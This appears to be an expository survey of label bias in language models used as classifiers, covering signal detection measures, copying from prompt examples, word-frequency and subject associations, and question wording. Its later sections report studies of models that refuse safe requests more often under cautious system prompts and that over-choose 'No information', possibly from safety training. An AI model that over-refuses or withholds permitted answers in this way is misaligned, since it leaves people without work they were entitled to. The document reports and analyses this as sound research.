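# Label bias in language models used as classifiers, and its effects on high-stakes labelling

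## What it means for a model to favour a label

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of categories. For example, a post might be labelled hateful or acceptable, a patient's message urgent or routine, and a news report by the type of event it covers, such as a riot or an assassination. People used to do this by hand or train a separate program for each task on thousands of labelled examples. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, needs only a written instruction. Researchers and companies now use these models to label more texts than any human team could read.

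Label bias is a model's tendency to assign some labels more often, and others less often, than the texts warrant. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) found substantial label bias in ten models across 279 classification tasks. Other researchers use "response bias" or "prediction bias" to mean much the same thing.

In a bad case, a model gives almost every item the same label. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tests language models on financial transactions, one in three of which is illicit. Without solved examples, six of the seven models labelled between 2.91 and 3.00 times as many transactions illicit as really were, and a ratio of 3 means that the model flagged every transaction. Models can also underuse the label that matters most. On the Bengali social media posts of *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), language models used the label "hateful" only a fifth as often as human annotators did, and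 "neutral" 1.27 times as often.

### From a prompt to a label

To use a language model as a classifier, an operator writes a prompt that states the task, lists the permitted labels and contains the text to classify. For example, the operator might ask whether a message describes a danger to someone's life, require the answer "Yes" or "No", and then quote the message. The prompt may also include a few labelled examples.

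The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If the operator has access to these probabilities, the program compares p(y | x, C) for each permitted label y, where x is the text and C is the prompt context, and takes the label with the highest value. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) also pools the probability of "Yes" with that of "Yes" preceded by a space, because the model treats the two as different tokens. If the provider hides the probabilities, the operator lets the model write its answer and reads the label from that answer.

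In this procedure, the probability of "Yes" can depend on more than the message. The model is choosing between label names, as *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) points out, and one name can be more probable than another before the model reads the message. If the model favours "No" in this way, it may still label a message with strong signs of danger "Yes", but it will label a message with faint signs "No".

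Bhatt and Ivanova tested twelve open models. On yes-or-no questions, all twelve moderately favoured "No", although "Yes" was correct half the time. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with three numbered answers, the models strongly favoured answer "1". One of them, Llama 3.1-8B, never gave answer "2", although it was correct for a third of the questions. Larger models, and models with extra training in following instructions, usually spread their labels more evenly. An even spread was the right standard only because the test sets contained equal numbers of each label. If "Yes" were correct for only one text in ten, a model that answered "Yes" half the time would be badly biased.

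The tilt in a model's probabilities can differ in size from the tilt in its labels, and Reif and Schwartz recommend measuring both. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 55% and "No" 45% on every text has only a small tilt in its probabilities, but it labels every text "Yes". A model's average probabilities can also be lopsided while it does equally well on both classes, and the tilt then shows in the labels only on harder texts. The definition above concerns the labels because sending an ambulance or removing a post depends on them, and a tilt in the probabilities is one way they can go wrong.

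### Four outcomes and two models

Many high-stakes tasks have two labels. The positive label is the one that triggers action, such as "emergency", "unsafe" or "at risk". To check a model, evaluators compare its labels with reference labels, which usually come from human experts. Each text then falls into one of four cells.

| | Model gives the positive label | Model gives the negative label |
|---|---|---|
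| **Reference label is positive** | True positive (TP) | Missed label, or false negative (FN) |
| **Reference label is negative** | Over-assigned label, or false positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, defines the usual rates. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly positive cases that the model labels positive, TP / (TP + FN). Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it labels negative, TN / (TN + FP). Precision is the share of positively labelled cases that are truly positive, TP / (TP + FP). Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct. We also need prevalence, the share of all cases that are truly positive, (TP + FN) / all, which depends only on the texts.

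Imagine 100 messages, of which 50 describe a real danger. Two models label them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages caught, of 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Harmless messages wrongly flagged, of 50 | 15 | 5 |
| Messages flagged in total | 60 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 70% | 90% |
| Precision | 75% | 87.5% |

The two models are equally accurate, but when 50 alarms are due, A raises 60 and B raises 40. Someone who answered every alarm from A would make 15 wasted trips and miss 5 people in danger, while with B they would make 5 wasted trips and miss 15 people. Both models have label bias, equal in size but opposite in direction.

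Accuracy is a less reliable guide when positive cases are rare because, as Anglin notes, a model can then score highly while almost never giving the positive label. Many researchers therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. But F1 leaves out true negatives. A scores 0.82 and B 0.78 only because A flags more cases.

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, show how strongly models can favour a label. They gave 15 language models pairs of clinical notes, one with a planted medical error and one without, and the models judged each note separately. Because half the notes contain an error, a program that always answers "error" reaches an F1 of 2/3 but never gets both notes in a pair right. The models came close to this behaviour. On one English test set, the three models with the highest F1 were the three that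 got both notes right least often, in 4.5 to 5.9% of pairs.

### Ability and threshold

Signal detection theory describes the difference between A and B more cleanly. Engineers and psychologists developed it to study observers who must decide whether a faint signal is present. A sentry reports fainter noises in wartime than in peacetime, so he catches more intruders and raises more false alarms, although his hearing has not changed. The theory uses one number for how well he hears and another for how readily he reports.

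In signal detection theory, each text gives the labeller some amount of evidence for the positive label. Dangerous messages give more evidence on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The labeller sets a threshold and flags every text above it. Discriminability, d', is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Both can be calculated from two rates: the hit rate, H, which is sensitivity, and the false alarm rate, FA, which is one minus specificity.

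d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. It turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A negative c means that the labeller favours the positive label, and a positive c means that it favours the negative label.

For model A, H is 0.9 and FA is 0.3, so d' = 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.81, and c = −(1.28 − 0.52) / 2, or about −0.38. For model B, H is 0.7 and FA is 0.1, which gives the same d' of 1.81 and a c of about +0.38. The two models distinguish dangerous messages from harmless ones equally well and differ only in their threshold for labelling a message dangerous.

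With its line at the midpoint, either model would catch about 41 dangerous messages, wrongly flag about 9 harmless ones and be right 82% of the time. The leaning therefore lowers each model's accuracy by less than two points but changes the number of alarms by ten per hundred messages, so it can be hard to see in a table of accuracies.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real pair of models like A and B. On When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell when a request needs an outside software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini reach balanced accuracies (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most requests, needed or not.

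Two models in Zhang and Beheshti's results also differ in bias but hardly in skill. Qwen 3-32B has an average sensitivity of 69.4% and specificity of 51.4%, while UltraMedical 70B has 47.0% and 73.5%. Putting these rates through the formulas gives d' values of about 0.54 and 0.55, and criteria of about −0.24 and +0.35. A hospital that swapped one model for the other would spot errors with about the same skill but get a very different number of alerts.

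Researchers can also test this separation. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by a human or an AI. The experimenters changed the order of the two answer options and, in some prompts, said that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts were AI-written. If the theory fits, these changes should shift the decision threshold without changing d'.

The formulas for both numbers assume that the evidence is equally spread out in the two groups, which may not hold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three models' confidence in their own factual answers and found that it failed in all 42 conditions. A d' computed from a single pair of rates is therefore an approximation, and a small difference in d' between two models may come from the assumption.

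The criterion covers any tendency to favour a label, whatever its cause. Dong and colleagues separated two causes, a preference for a word and a high threshold for acting, by also asking each question in reversed form ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "No" meant "act". In four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "No". The other twelve stayed cautious whichever word meant "act". Both causes produce label bias, but the difference matters when writing prompts, because rewording the question can reverse a bias caused by a word preference and has much less effect on one caused by a high threshold.

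On a set where half the cases are positive, a model gives the correct number of positive labels if and only if its criterion is zero, which is the midpoint. But when positive cases are rare, a model with a criterion of zero gives the positive label too often.

### Faults that resemble label bias

A classifier can make errors without having label bias. A model that misses 10 of the 50 dangerous messages and wrongly flags 10 of the 50 harmless ones is 80% accurate, like A and B, but it flags exactly 50 messages because its two kinds of error cancel out. This is random error, and it still harms the people affected by the 20 wrong labels.

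Chance can also make a model look biased when it isn't. Anglin's paper is largely about this problem. It gives the example of a classifier that finds 88% of positive cases in a sample of just 30, where the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 96%. For our fifty dangerous messages, the same method puts model A's sensitivity between 79% and 96% and model B's between 56% and 81%, which is just about enough to tell the two models apart. If there had been only ten messages, and A had caught nine and B seven, we couldn't rule out that the models were equally sensitive.

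Poor discriminability is a separate problem from label bias, though the two often occur together. In Zhang and Beheshti's study, Gemma 3-4B flagged 94.2% of the notes with errors and cleared only 7.2% of those without, which gives a d' of only about 0.1 and a criterion of about −1.5. Qwen 3-8B distinguished the notes almost as poorly, with a sensitivity of 56.4% and a specificity of 49.4%, but its average criterion was close to zero. Shifting Gemma's decision threshold would reduce the number of alerts, but the remaining ones would still be too unreliable to be useful.

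However, part of Qwen's neutrality comes from averaging over different leanings, since it flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. A model's label bias depends on the task and the prompt, so an average over several tasks can hide it.

Overconfidence differs from label bias in that it concerns how sure a model is rather than which label it gives. Researchers often measure overconfidence by calibration error, the average gap between a model's reported confidence and its accuracy. Cacioli points out that a model with no discriminability can still score perfectly on this measure if it is wrong exactly as often as its confidence implies.

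A case from accounting shows why favouring a label and being overconfident need different treatment. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether passages from company reports satisfied particular accounting rules, with the labels "complied", "not complied" and "not applicable". Human analysts then labelled the 8,837 pairs of rule and passage on which the models had disagreed. GPT-4.1 had labelled 95.5% of these pairs "not complied", while the analysts gave that label to 15.8%. GPT-4.1 was also extremely overconfident. The researchers applied temperature scaling, a standard remedy that divides all of a model's scores by one number, and the calibration error fell from 0.811 to 0.508 but no further. Dividing every score by the same number lowers the reported confidence but doesn't change which score is highest, so the label stays the same.

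The 95.5% probably overstates GPT-4.1's general leaning, because a set of disputed cases overrepresents those where one model disagrees with the other two. But the leaning is still large on the full set of 20,000 pairs, where GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" on 47% of the pairs that the majority of the three models called "not applicable".

In public debate, "bias" in an AI system mostly means unequal treatment of social groups. Zhang and Beheshti distinguish demographic bias (which patients a model treats differently) from prediction bias (which answer it defaults to). Either can occur without the other. A model might over-flag men and women at the same rate, or it might over-flag one group and under-flag the other by the same amount, so that its total number of flags is correct.

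Finally, a model may give a label very often because the label is very often correct, so a flag rate shows label bias only when compared with the prevalence. If an emergency line mostly receives emergencies, its classifier should mostly output "emergency". Fixed cut-offs ignore this. Zhang and Beheshti class a model as biased towards "error" if it flags at least 60% of notes, and they apply that cut-off to all four of their test sets. In their Japanese set, 190 of the 295 notes (64%) contain an error. MedGemma 27B flagged 65% of the notes and so counts as biased, although its total is almost exactly right. Qwen 3-32B flagged 56% and counts as balanced, although it flagged fewer notes than actually contain an error.

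### Two hard cases

Suppose a crisis service tells its screening model to flag every message it is unsure about. The model will over-flag, as intended, so it may seem odd to call it biased.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured the effect of such instructions in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight families of system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's text) and counted a refusal as the positive label. Some of the prompts told the model to refuse by default if it was unsure whether a request was safe. The average criterion was 0.30 under prompts that put refusal first and 0.55 under prompts that put answering first, and it was lower under the refusal-first prompts for all 13 models. The prompt family had a much smaller effect on d', which varied from model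 to model. More precise instructions made the models refuse more often without reliably making them better at telling safe from unsafe requests.

An instruction to be cautious seems mostly to shift the threshold at which a model chooses a label, though the evidence is thinner for the newest systems. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 requests for each prompt, compared with 850 for the other ten.

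A definition of label bias should not depend on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the crisis service can reasonably call back someone whose message has a 15% chance of being dangerous. One could argue that its model therefore has no label bias, because it flags the messages the service has decided to flag. But under that definition, two services that weighed the errors differently would disagree about whether the same labels were biased, and neither could answer without first deciding how bad a missed danger is.

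It seems better to judge what the texts warrant by the meaning of the label, and to treat the harm from each kind of mistake as a reason for setting the threshold higher or lower. On this reading, the screening model does have label bias, and the service chose it. Calling it bias doesn't imply blame, but it is a useful reminder that the number of flags will overstate the number of people in danger, and that the instruction may have moved the threshold much further than anyone meant, or hardly at all. Zhang and Beheshti similarly accept over-flagging models as a first filter, provided that a clinician reviews every flag and the errors being screened for are common enough that most of the clinician's time isn't spent on false alarms.

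The other hard case is a model that follows a badly worded definition exactly. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, found an example when Llama 3.3-70B sorted news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event, using a codebook (the written rules for annotators). The model assigned "assassination" to 30% of the reports that human coders had placed under "other". The codebook defined assassination as deliberate targeting, but under a clarification further down, the label also applied whenever someone found a body with bullet wounds or marks of torture. A model that follows the clarification will call unexplained killings assassinations. Tai and Li added a requirement that the report indicate that somebody had singled out the victim, and they replaced the definition of "other" as "whatever fits nowhere else" with a positive one. On new reports, the F1 for "other"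 rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

Whether that model had label bias depends on the standard used to judge its labels. It gave "assassination" too often compared with the reference labels, but it followed the clarification. Tai and Li therefore treat the codebook and the model as one system. Before changing anything, they read five to ten of the disputed texts and ask which label the written rule supports. If the rule clearly supports the reference label, the model is at fault. If the rule is vague or contradicts itself, the rule needs repair, and adjusting the model's scores would only hide the defect. Sometimes the reference labels are the problem. In the same dataset, near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses carried different labels.

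In most real cases, the model and the codebook will both contribute. With a second codebook, on how politicians claim credit for European summits, Llama assigned the label "descriptive" 70 times when it should have done so 50 times. Tai and Li traced this to two rules that contradicted each other on statements about what Europe "must" do. Under the same rules, another model, Gemma 4-31B, had the most trouble with a different label.

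In the accounting study, the prompt told all three models to treat any missing disclosure as "not complied", which may well explain part of GPT-4.1's leaning towards that label. But the wording cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the same prompt and leaned the other way. It gave "not complied" to only 13% of the disputed pairs that the analysts had labelled "not complied", and it over-used "not applicable".

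## Causes in the examples, the training text and the tuning

A badly worded rule can cause label bias, but there are other possible causes. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* sorts these by the three terms in p(y | x, C). A model may favour a label name y before it is given any task. The context C may push it towards a label, mainly through the solved examples in the prompt. The texts x may also come from a field whose vocabulary the model associates with one label, whatever the content of a particular text. Developers can change all of these biases when they tune a model, which means training it further to follow instructions and avoid harm.

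### Copying from the examples

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that a model may copy labels from the solved examples in its prompt. They tested several sizes of GPT-3 and took much of their evidence from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled "Positive" or "Negative". Reordering the same four examples could change the accuracy of a small GPT-3 model from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%.

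Researchers changed the mix of examples in the prompt and counted how often the model answered "Positive" on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. When one label outnumbered the other in the prompt, the model gave that label far too often. This is called majority-label bias, and it can make one example worse than none. On a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with a single example, because the model often repeated the only label in the prompt.

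GPT-3 repeated answers from its examples more often than the data justified. In a test of factual knowledge, it was given four completed statements and then had to complete another, such as "Obama was born in". It repeated one of the four answers 50.2% of the time, although one of them was correct only 24.7% of the time. Some imitation would be reasonable if the operator had drawn the examples at random, since their labels would then give some indication of how common each class is, but four examples are a very small sample.

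Recency bias is the tendency to copy the labels nearest the end of the prompt. After two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, GPT-3 was strongly biased towards "Negative". After three positive reviews and then one negative, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time, so the last example outweighed the three before it. The effect was more gradual in the factual test, where GPT-3 repeated the answer from each of the first two examples about 8 percentage points too often, the answer from the third 14 points too often and the answer from the fourth 16 points too often.

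The bias is present even when there is nothing to classify. Zhao and colleagues gave a model one negative example, one positive example, and then the string "N/A" in place of a review. The model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, where an unbiased model would give 50%.

An operator can easily introduce label bias while trying to fix another problem. For example, a crisis service might find that its model missed a suicidal message and add that message to the end of the prompt as a new example. The model may then catch more messages like it, but if it behaves like GPT-3, it will also be more likely to label every other message "at risk". Adding more examples would not necessarily help, since GPT-3's accuracy still varied widely between prompts with 16 examples.

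### An LLM judge that copied in only one direction

GPT-3 is old, and the SST-2 results come from one of its smaller versions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) looked for the same effect in an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge was Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. It compared a video model's answers with reference answers and output "Yes" to accept an answer or "No" to reject it.

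The questions came from two datasets. NExT-QA has 52,044 questions about 5,440 videos, and its reference answers are often phrases. MSVD-QA has 50,505 questions about 1,970 short clips, and nearly all its reference answers are single words. For each dataset, two annotators labelled a sample of 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and another language model settled their disagreements. The judge saw the same 200 answers each time, and only the four solved examples in its prompt changed.

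| Labels of the four examples | NExT-QA: judge accepts (humans: 56.5%) | NExT-QA: wrongly accepted / wrongly rejected | MSVD-QA: judge accepts (humans: 63.5%) | MSVD-QA: wrongly accepted / wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 "Yes", 3 "No" | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 2 "Yes", 2 "No" (first set) | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 2 "Yes", 2 "No" (second set) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
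| 3 "Yes", 1 "No" | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |

With three "Yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than the humans' on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. Three "No" examples did not lower its acceptance rate.

The counts also show that the three-"Yes" prompt lowered the judge's threshold for accepting answers (the criterion) but left its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (d') about the same. With acceptance as the positive label, the prompt gives a d' of about 0.84 on NExT-QA, within the range of 0.43 to 0.93 for the other three prompts, but a criterion of −1.12, compared with −0.08 to −0.16 for the others. On MSVD-QA, the d' is 0.71 (0.56 to 0.95 for the others) and the criterion is −0.91 (−0.23 to −0.32 for the others).

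The judge disagreed with the humans on 73 of the 200 NExT-QA answers under the three-"Yes" prompt and on 63 to 82 under the other prompts, so accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The low d' probably also helps to explain the size of the jump. A judge that can barely tell right answers from wrong ones has many cases close to its threshold, so a moderate shift changes many verdicts.

The increase in the one-sided result is large and appears on both datasets, but it comes from a single set of examples, which also had a different mix of question types from the other sets. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the mix cannot explain a jump of this size, because the judge's acceptance rate differed by only about 9 points between question types. Recency bias is another possible explanation, since the examples in each set were in a fixed order and the last label was therefore always the same.

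They also point to a separate run with one example instead of four, in which a "Yes" example produced acceptance rates 5 to 7 points higher on average than a "No" example. This is weak support, because the acceptance rate on NExT-QA varied by 18 points depending on which example was used.

The lack of a decrease in acceptance is even less certain, because it was found with only one set of three "No" examples, and four might have had an effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards accepting answers, so "Yes" examples add to that bias while "No" examples must first cancel it. But with balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the humans did in three of four cases, so the acceptance rates give little support to this explanation. The researchers present it as an interpretation, and they did not record the judge's scores for "Yes" and "No",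 which would have tested it directly.

GPT-3 copied the majority label whichever label it was, so the one-sided pattern may be specific to this judge or this task. The pattern would still matter in practice because, as Ahmad and colleagues note, people tend to pick good answers as their examples, which fills the prompt with "Yes" labels.

### Words that are common in the training text

A model can favour a label even when the prompt contains no examples, because training makes it more likely to choose label names that are common words in its training text. Zhao and colleagues call this common-token bias.

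The main evidence that GPT-3 favours label names common in ordinary text comes from a task with 14 equally frequent topics. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 topics, how often GPT-3 chose a label name had a correlation of 0.67 with how often that name appears in ordinary text. In the factual test, GPT-3 also often gave a common name such as "America" when the right answer was a rare one.

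A correlation of 0.67 means that word frequency accounts for about 45% of the variation between labels, so other factors must explain the rest. The estimate is also imprecise because there are only 14 labels, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The correlation does not prove that frequency is the cause, since "book" may be a broader idea than "artist" and fit more of the texts.

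If a label's frequency in the training text does matter, the choice of label names affects how often a model flags a case. The model would be biased against a rare clinical term for the positive label and towards a common word such as "none". Operators can avoid part of this bias by asking a yes-or-no question for every category, but Bhatt and Ivanova also found an imbalance between "Yes" and "No" in the twelve models they tested.

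### Associations with the subject

The subject of the texts can also bias a model towards one label. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* calls this domain-label bias and introduces it with a hypothetical model that reads descriptions of patients and labels each patient "sick" or "healthy". In ordinary text, medical descriptions mostly concern people who are ill, so the model may associate medical vocabulary in general with "sick". It would then lean towards "sick" even for a healthy patient.

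GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was tested on tweets with the labels "hate" and "neutral". Given strings of random English words, it favoured neither label. When the random words came from the tweets themselves, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05, although the strings had no grammar and made no statement. The same test on film reviews produced no such shift.

They define the size of domain-label bias as half the summed difference between the two sets of probabilities:

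bias = ½ Σ | P(y | random English words) − P(y | random words from the dataset) |

The sum is over all labels y. If "no preference" means 0.5 for each label, the value for the tweets is ½ × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45, out of a maximum of 0.5.

GPT-J also labelled most of the real tweets "hate", when only about half were hateful, so its leaning towards that label carries over to real texts. Taken alone, 0.95 might be a fair answer, because a string of words drawn from these tweets will usually contain some slurs, and a human reader might also call it hateful.

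Across 24 datasets, the bias was largest in detection tasks, such as finding hate, irony or offensive language, and smallest in judging whether one sentence follows from another. Sentiment tasks were mostly in between, though the bias was larger for unusual material such as financial statements and poems. On the datasets with the most domain-label bias, GPT-J rarely did better than random guessing. The different sizes of GPT-3 tested were most biased on much the same datasets, which suggests that the bias comes more from the kind of text and the label names than from one model's training.

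This pattern is worrying because high-stakes labelling happens in detection tasks. The usual remedies, adding examples and using a larger model, did not help. On three tweet tasks, GPT-J's average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for each label) was 56.0 without examples, 50.8 with eight and 53.7 with sixteen. Larger versions of GPT-3, up to 175 billion parameters, did no better than small ones on the affected tasks.

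The bias disappeared when the researchers replaced the label names "hate" and "neutral" with the letters X and Y. Random words from the tweets then biased GPT-J no more than random English words did. This is good evidence that the bias comes from a learned association between the tweets' vocabulary and the word "hate". But the association is also useful, because the meaningful names helped GPT-J understand the task. After the researchers corrected for the bias, GPT-J labelled the tweets better with "hate" and "neutral" than with X and Y.

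Models gave the label "hateful" far too rarely on the Bengali posts in *MultiSoc-4D*, although domain-label bias might lead us to expect them always to over-report hate. The models, the language and the label set all differ from those in the tweet experiment, so the comparison cannot show which of them reversed the direction of the bias. It does show that an operator cannot predict from the subject alone which way a model will lean.

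### Instruction tuning

GPT-3 and GPT-J are raw text predictors. Most models in use today have also gone through instruction tuning, in which developers train them on requests paired with good responses. This might reduce label bias, because it trains the model to answer the question instead of continuing the prompt with a likely word. The tuned models in Bhatt and Ivanova's study usually spread their labels more evenly, which fits this expectation.

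In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, Kumar (2026) tested raw and instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA-8B on 1,000 Reuters news articles from 1987. Each version judged whether each article expressed each of 20 topics. The share of articles given a topic differed from the true share by an average of 10.45 percentage points for the raw version and 5.54 points for the tuned one. The raw version assigned the most frequent topic, company earnings, too often and missed most of the rare topics.

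These gaps are large compared with how often each topic occurs. An article in this set has 1.2 topics on average, so the average topic applies to only 6% of articles. The raw model's typical error was larger than that share, and the tuned model's was almost as large.

There are several reasons not to rely heavily on this comparison. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in masked words in a text instead of writing from left to right, so it may respond to tuning differently from ordinary language models. Kumar also chose the decision thresholds using 200 labelled examples, so the figures probably describe the leaning that remained after an adjustment. His account of individual topics contains errors, such as saying that the raw model gave "trade" too rarely and that the tuned model "still" gave it much too often. The developers have not published enough about the tuning to show which part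 of it made the difference, and Kumar does not claim that instruction tuning was the cause.

An older comparison suggests that tuning reduces label bias without removing it. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* reports an average macro-F1 on three tweet tasks of 47.4 for raw GPT-3 and 58.5 for an instruction-tuned relative, text-davinci-002. Adding a written description of the task barely helped the raw model (47.7) but raised the tuned one to 64.1. Correcting for label bias, estimated with random words from the tweets, raised the tuned model's score by another 13 points without the description and 4 points with it, so some bias had probably survived the tuning.

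### Safety training and cautious labels

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid claims they cannot support. It seems plausible that a model trained this way would choose the cautious label when it classifies texts. Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *ROBOTO2* about their own system, which helps experts judge whether a clinical trial's design could have distorted its result. A language model answers up to 22 questions about the trial, such as whether the participants knew which treatment they were getting. A flowchart then turns the answers into an overall rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

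Of 276 trials with child patients, the model working alone rated 101 as high risk, while experts rated 47 as high risk. The experts could see the model's answers as they worked and kept 57.6% of them. If those answers influenced the experts, independent ratings might have differed from the model's even more.

Chintalapati and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested chose "No information" too often. They write that this "may reflect cautiousness gained from safety and alignment training". Their comparison of four finished models cannot test this conjecture, because it does not include the same model with and without safety training.

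Other parts of the system could produce the same result. In the study of 276 trials, the system gave the model only three paragraphs of the trial report for each question. Where experts had marked the paragraph containing the evidence, the search method ranked it in the top three only 45.5% of the time. "No information" may therefore often have been the correct answer for the paragraphs the model received. Consistent with this, models leaned less towards cautious answers when they received more of the report.

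The flowchart adds to the effect. If the model answers "No information" about whether participants knew their treatment, the flowchart leads to the same follow-up question as a "Yes", about whether something went wrong as a result. A series of such answers can move a sound trial into a higher risk category, even if no single answer is far off. The count of 101 seems to come from GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than those the conjecture is about.

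To test the conjecture, researchers would need to compare one model before and after safety training on the same texts and prompts, and check whether the criterion moved while d' stayed the same. The two comparisons of raw and tuned models above come close, but neither separates safety training from the rest of instruction tuning. Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment with system prompts shows that an instruction to be careful can move the threshold in this way. Safety training might have a similar effect, but their experiment changed only the prompt.

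The conjecture also needs to specify which label counts as cautious. In the trial reviews, it is the label for not knowing. In content moderation, a cautious model might flag a borderline post to protect the people it targets, or leave it alone to avoid a false accusation. If safety training always made models flag more, it would be hard to explain why the models in *MultiSoc-4D* used "hateful" so rarely.

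### What happens inside the model

Copying from the examples and favouring common words are very different causes, but Zhao and colleagues found that they usually have the same effect on the output, which is a simple shift in the probabilities. The correction that improved GPT-J's labels on the tweets treats domain-label bias as a shift of this kind too. For two labels, we can write this shift as

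log( P(positive) / P(negative) ) = e(x) + b

where e(x) is the evidence in the text and b is a constant that depends on the prompt, the label names and the subject. In one of their film-review prompts, GPT-3 gave too many positive labels with the usual cut-off of 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.68, it was right 94% of the time. If we take 0.68 as the probability that GPT-3 assigned to an evenly balanced review, b is log(0.68 / 0.32), or about 0.75. A review with enough evidence for a probability of 40% would then come out at 59% and receive the wrong label.

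If the shift is the only problem, the model still has the information it needs, but its decision threshold is in the wrong place. The Llama judge's nearly constant d' and the improvement in GPT-J's labels after correction both support this view. But the equation describes only the model's output, not which parts of the network produce b.

Two kinds of component could plausibly produce label bias. Attention heads carry information from earlier words in the prompt to the place where the model writes its answer, so they could carry over the labels of the examples. Feed-forward layers transform the information at each position separately, and they could supply the learned link between abusive vocabulary and the word "hate". A researcher with access to a model's internal values could test this by switching off one component at a time and checking whether the label rates change while d' does not.

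The experiments in this section compare a model's inputs with its outputs, so they cannot establish the mechanism inside the model. Kumar offers two explanations for the effect of tuning on LLaDA. Tuning may make the scores for "yes" and "no" less noisy, or it may teach the model to treat the last position in a prompt as the place for an answer. He proposes deciding between these explanations by comparing the raw and tuned models' scores at each position, though this would not identify the attention heads or layers responsible.

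## Effects of question wording and answer options

Besides choosing solved examples and label names, the operator has to phrase the question and decide which answers to allow. The phrasing and the allowed answers can change how often a model gives a label, even when the texts stay the same.

### Yes-or-no questions

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025) tested whether language models do the same in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. He took nine two-way classification tasks on legal texts, seven in English and one each in German and Polish, and put 37,975 question variations to five models. In the neutral wording, the model chose between two named options, such as "Valid" and "Void" for a contract clause. Other wordings turned the first option into a yes-or-no question ("Is this clause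 valid?") or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with it.

In English, every model rejected the first option more often when the neutral question became a yes-or-no question, with increases of 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that the models tend to answer "no" whatever it means, which would differ from the human tendency. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish. On the 755 German texts, for example, the same change raised Llama 3.1-8B's rejections from 311 to 721 and lowered GPT-4o's from 623 to 472.

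The English results look different when the answers are sorted by meaning. The table gives the number of English texts, out of 3,394, for which each model rejected the first option.

| Model | Two named options | "Is this clause valid?" (answer "no") | "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" (answer "yes") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 479 | 1,391 | 2,004 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 2,088 | 2,660 |
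| Gemma 2-27B | 409 | 996 | 1,789 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 3,125 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,918 |

A simple preference for the word "no" would not produce the results in the last column. A model that answers "no" when asked whether it disagrees that a clause is valid is accepting the clause as valid, so extra "no" answers would make the last column lower than the first. Instead, the last column is higher for all five models. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to this question with the number of times the model chose the second option in the neutral wording, although "no" now corresponds to the first option.

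The counts fit better with a tendency to reject an option once the question puts it forward as a claim. They do not prove that tendency, because a human-like habit of saying "yes" would also raise the last column, and Braun tried only one prompt for each wording. But the effect of wording is clearly large, since Llama 3.1-8B rejected the first option for 14%, 41% or 59% of the same texts, depending on the question.

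A model that rejects a label more often can also miss more cases where the label applies. When a yes-or-no question replaced two named options, Gemma 2-27B's correct rejections rose by 117% and its wrong rejections rose by 330%.

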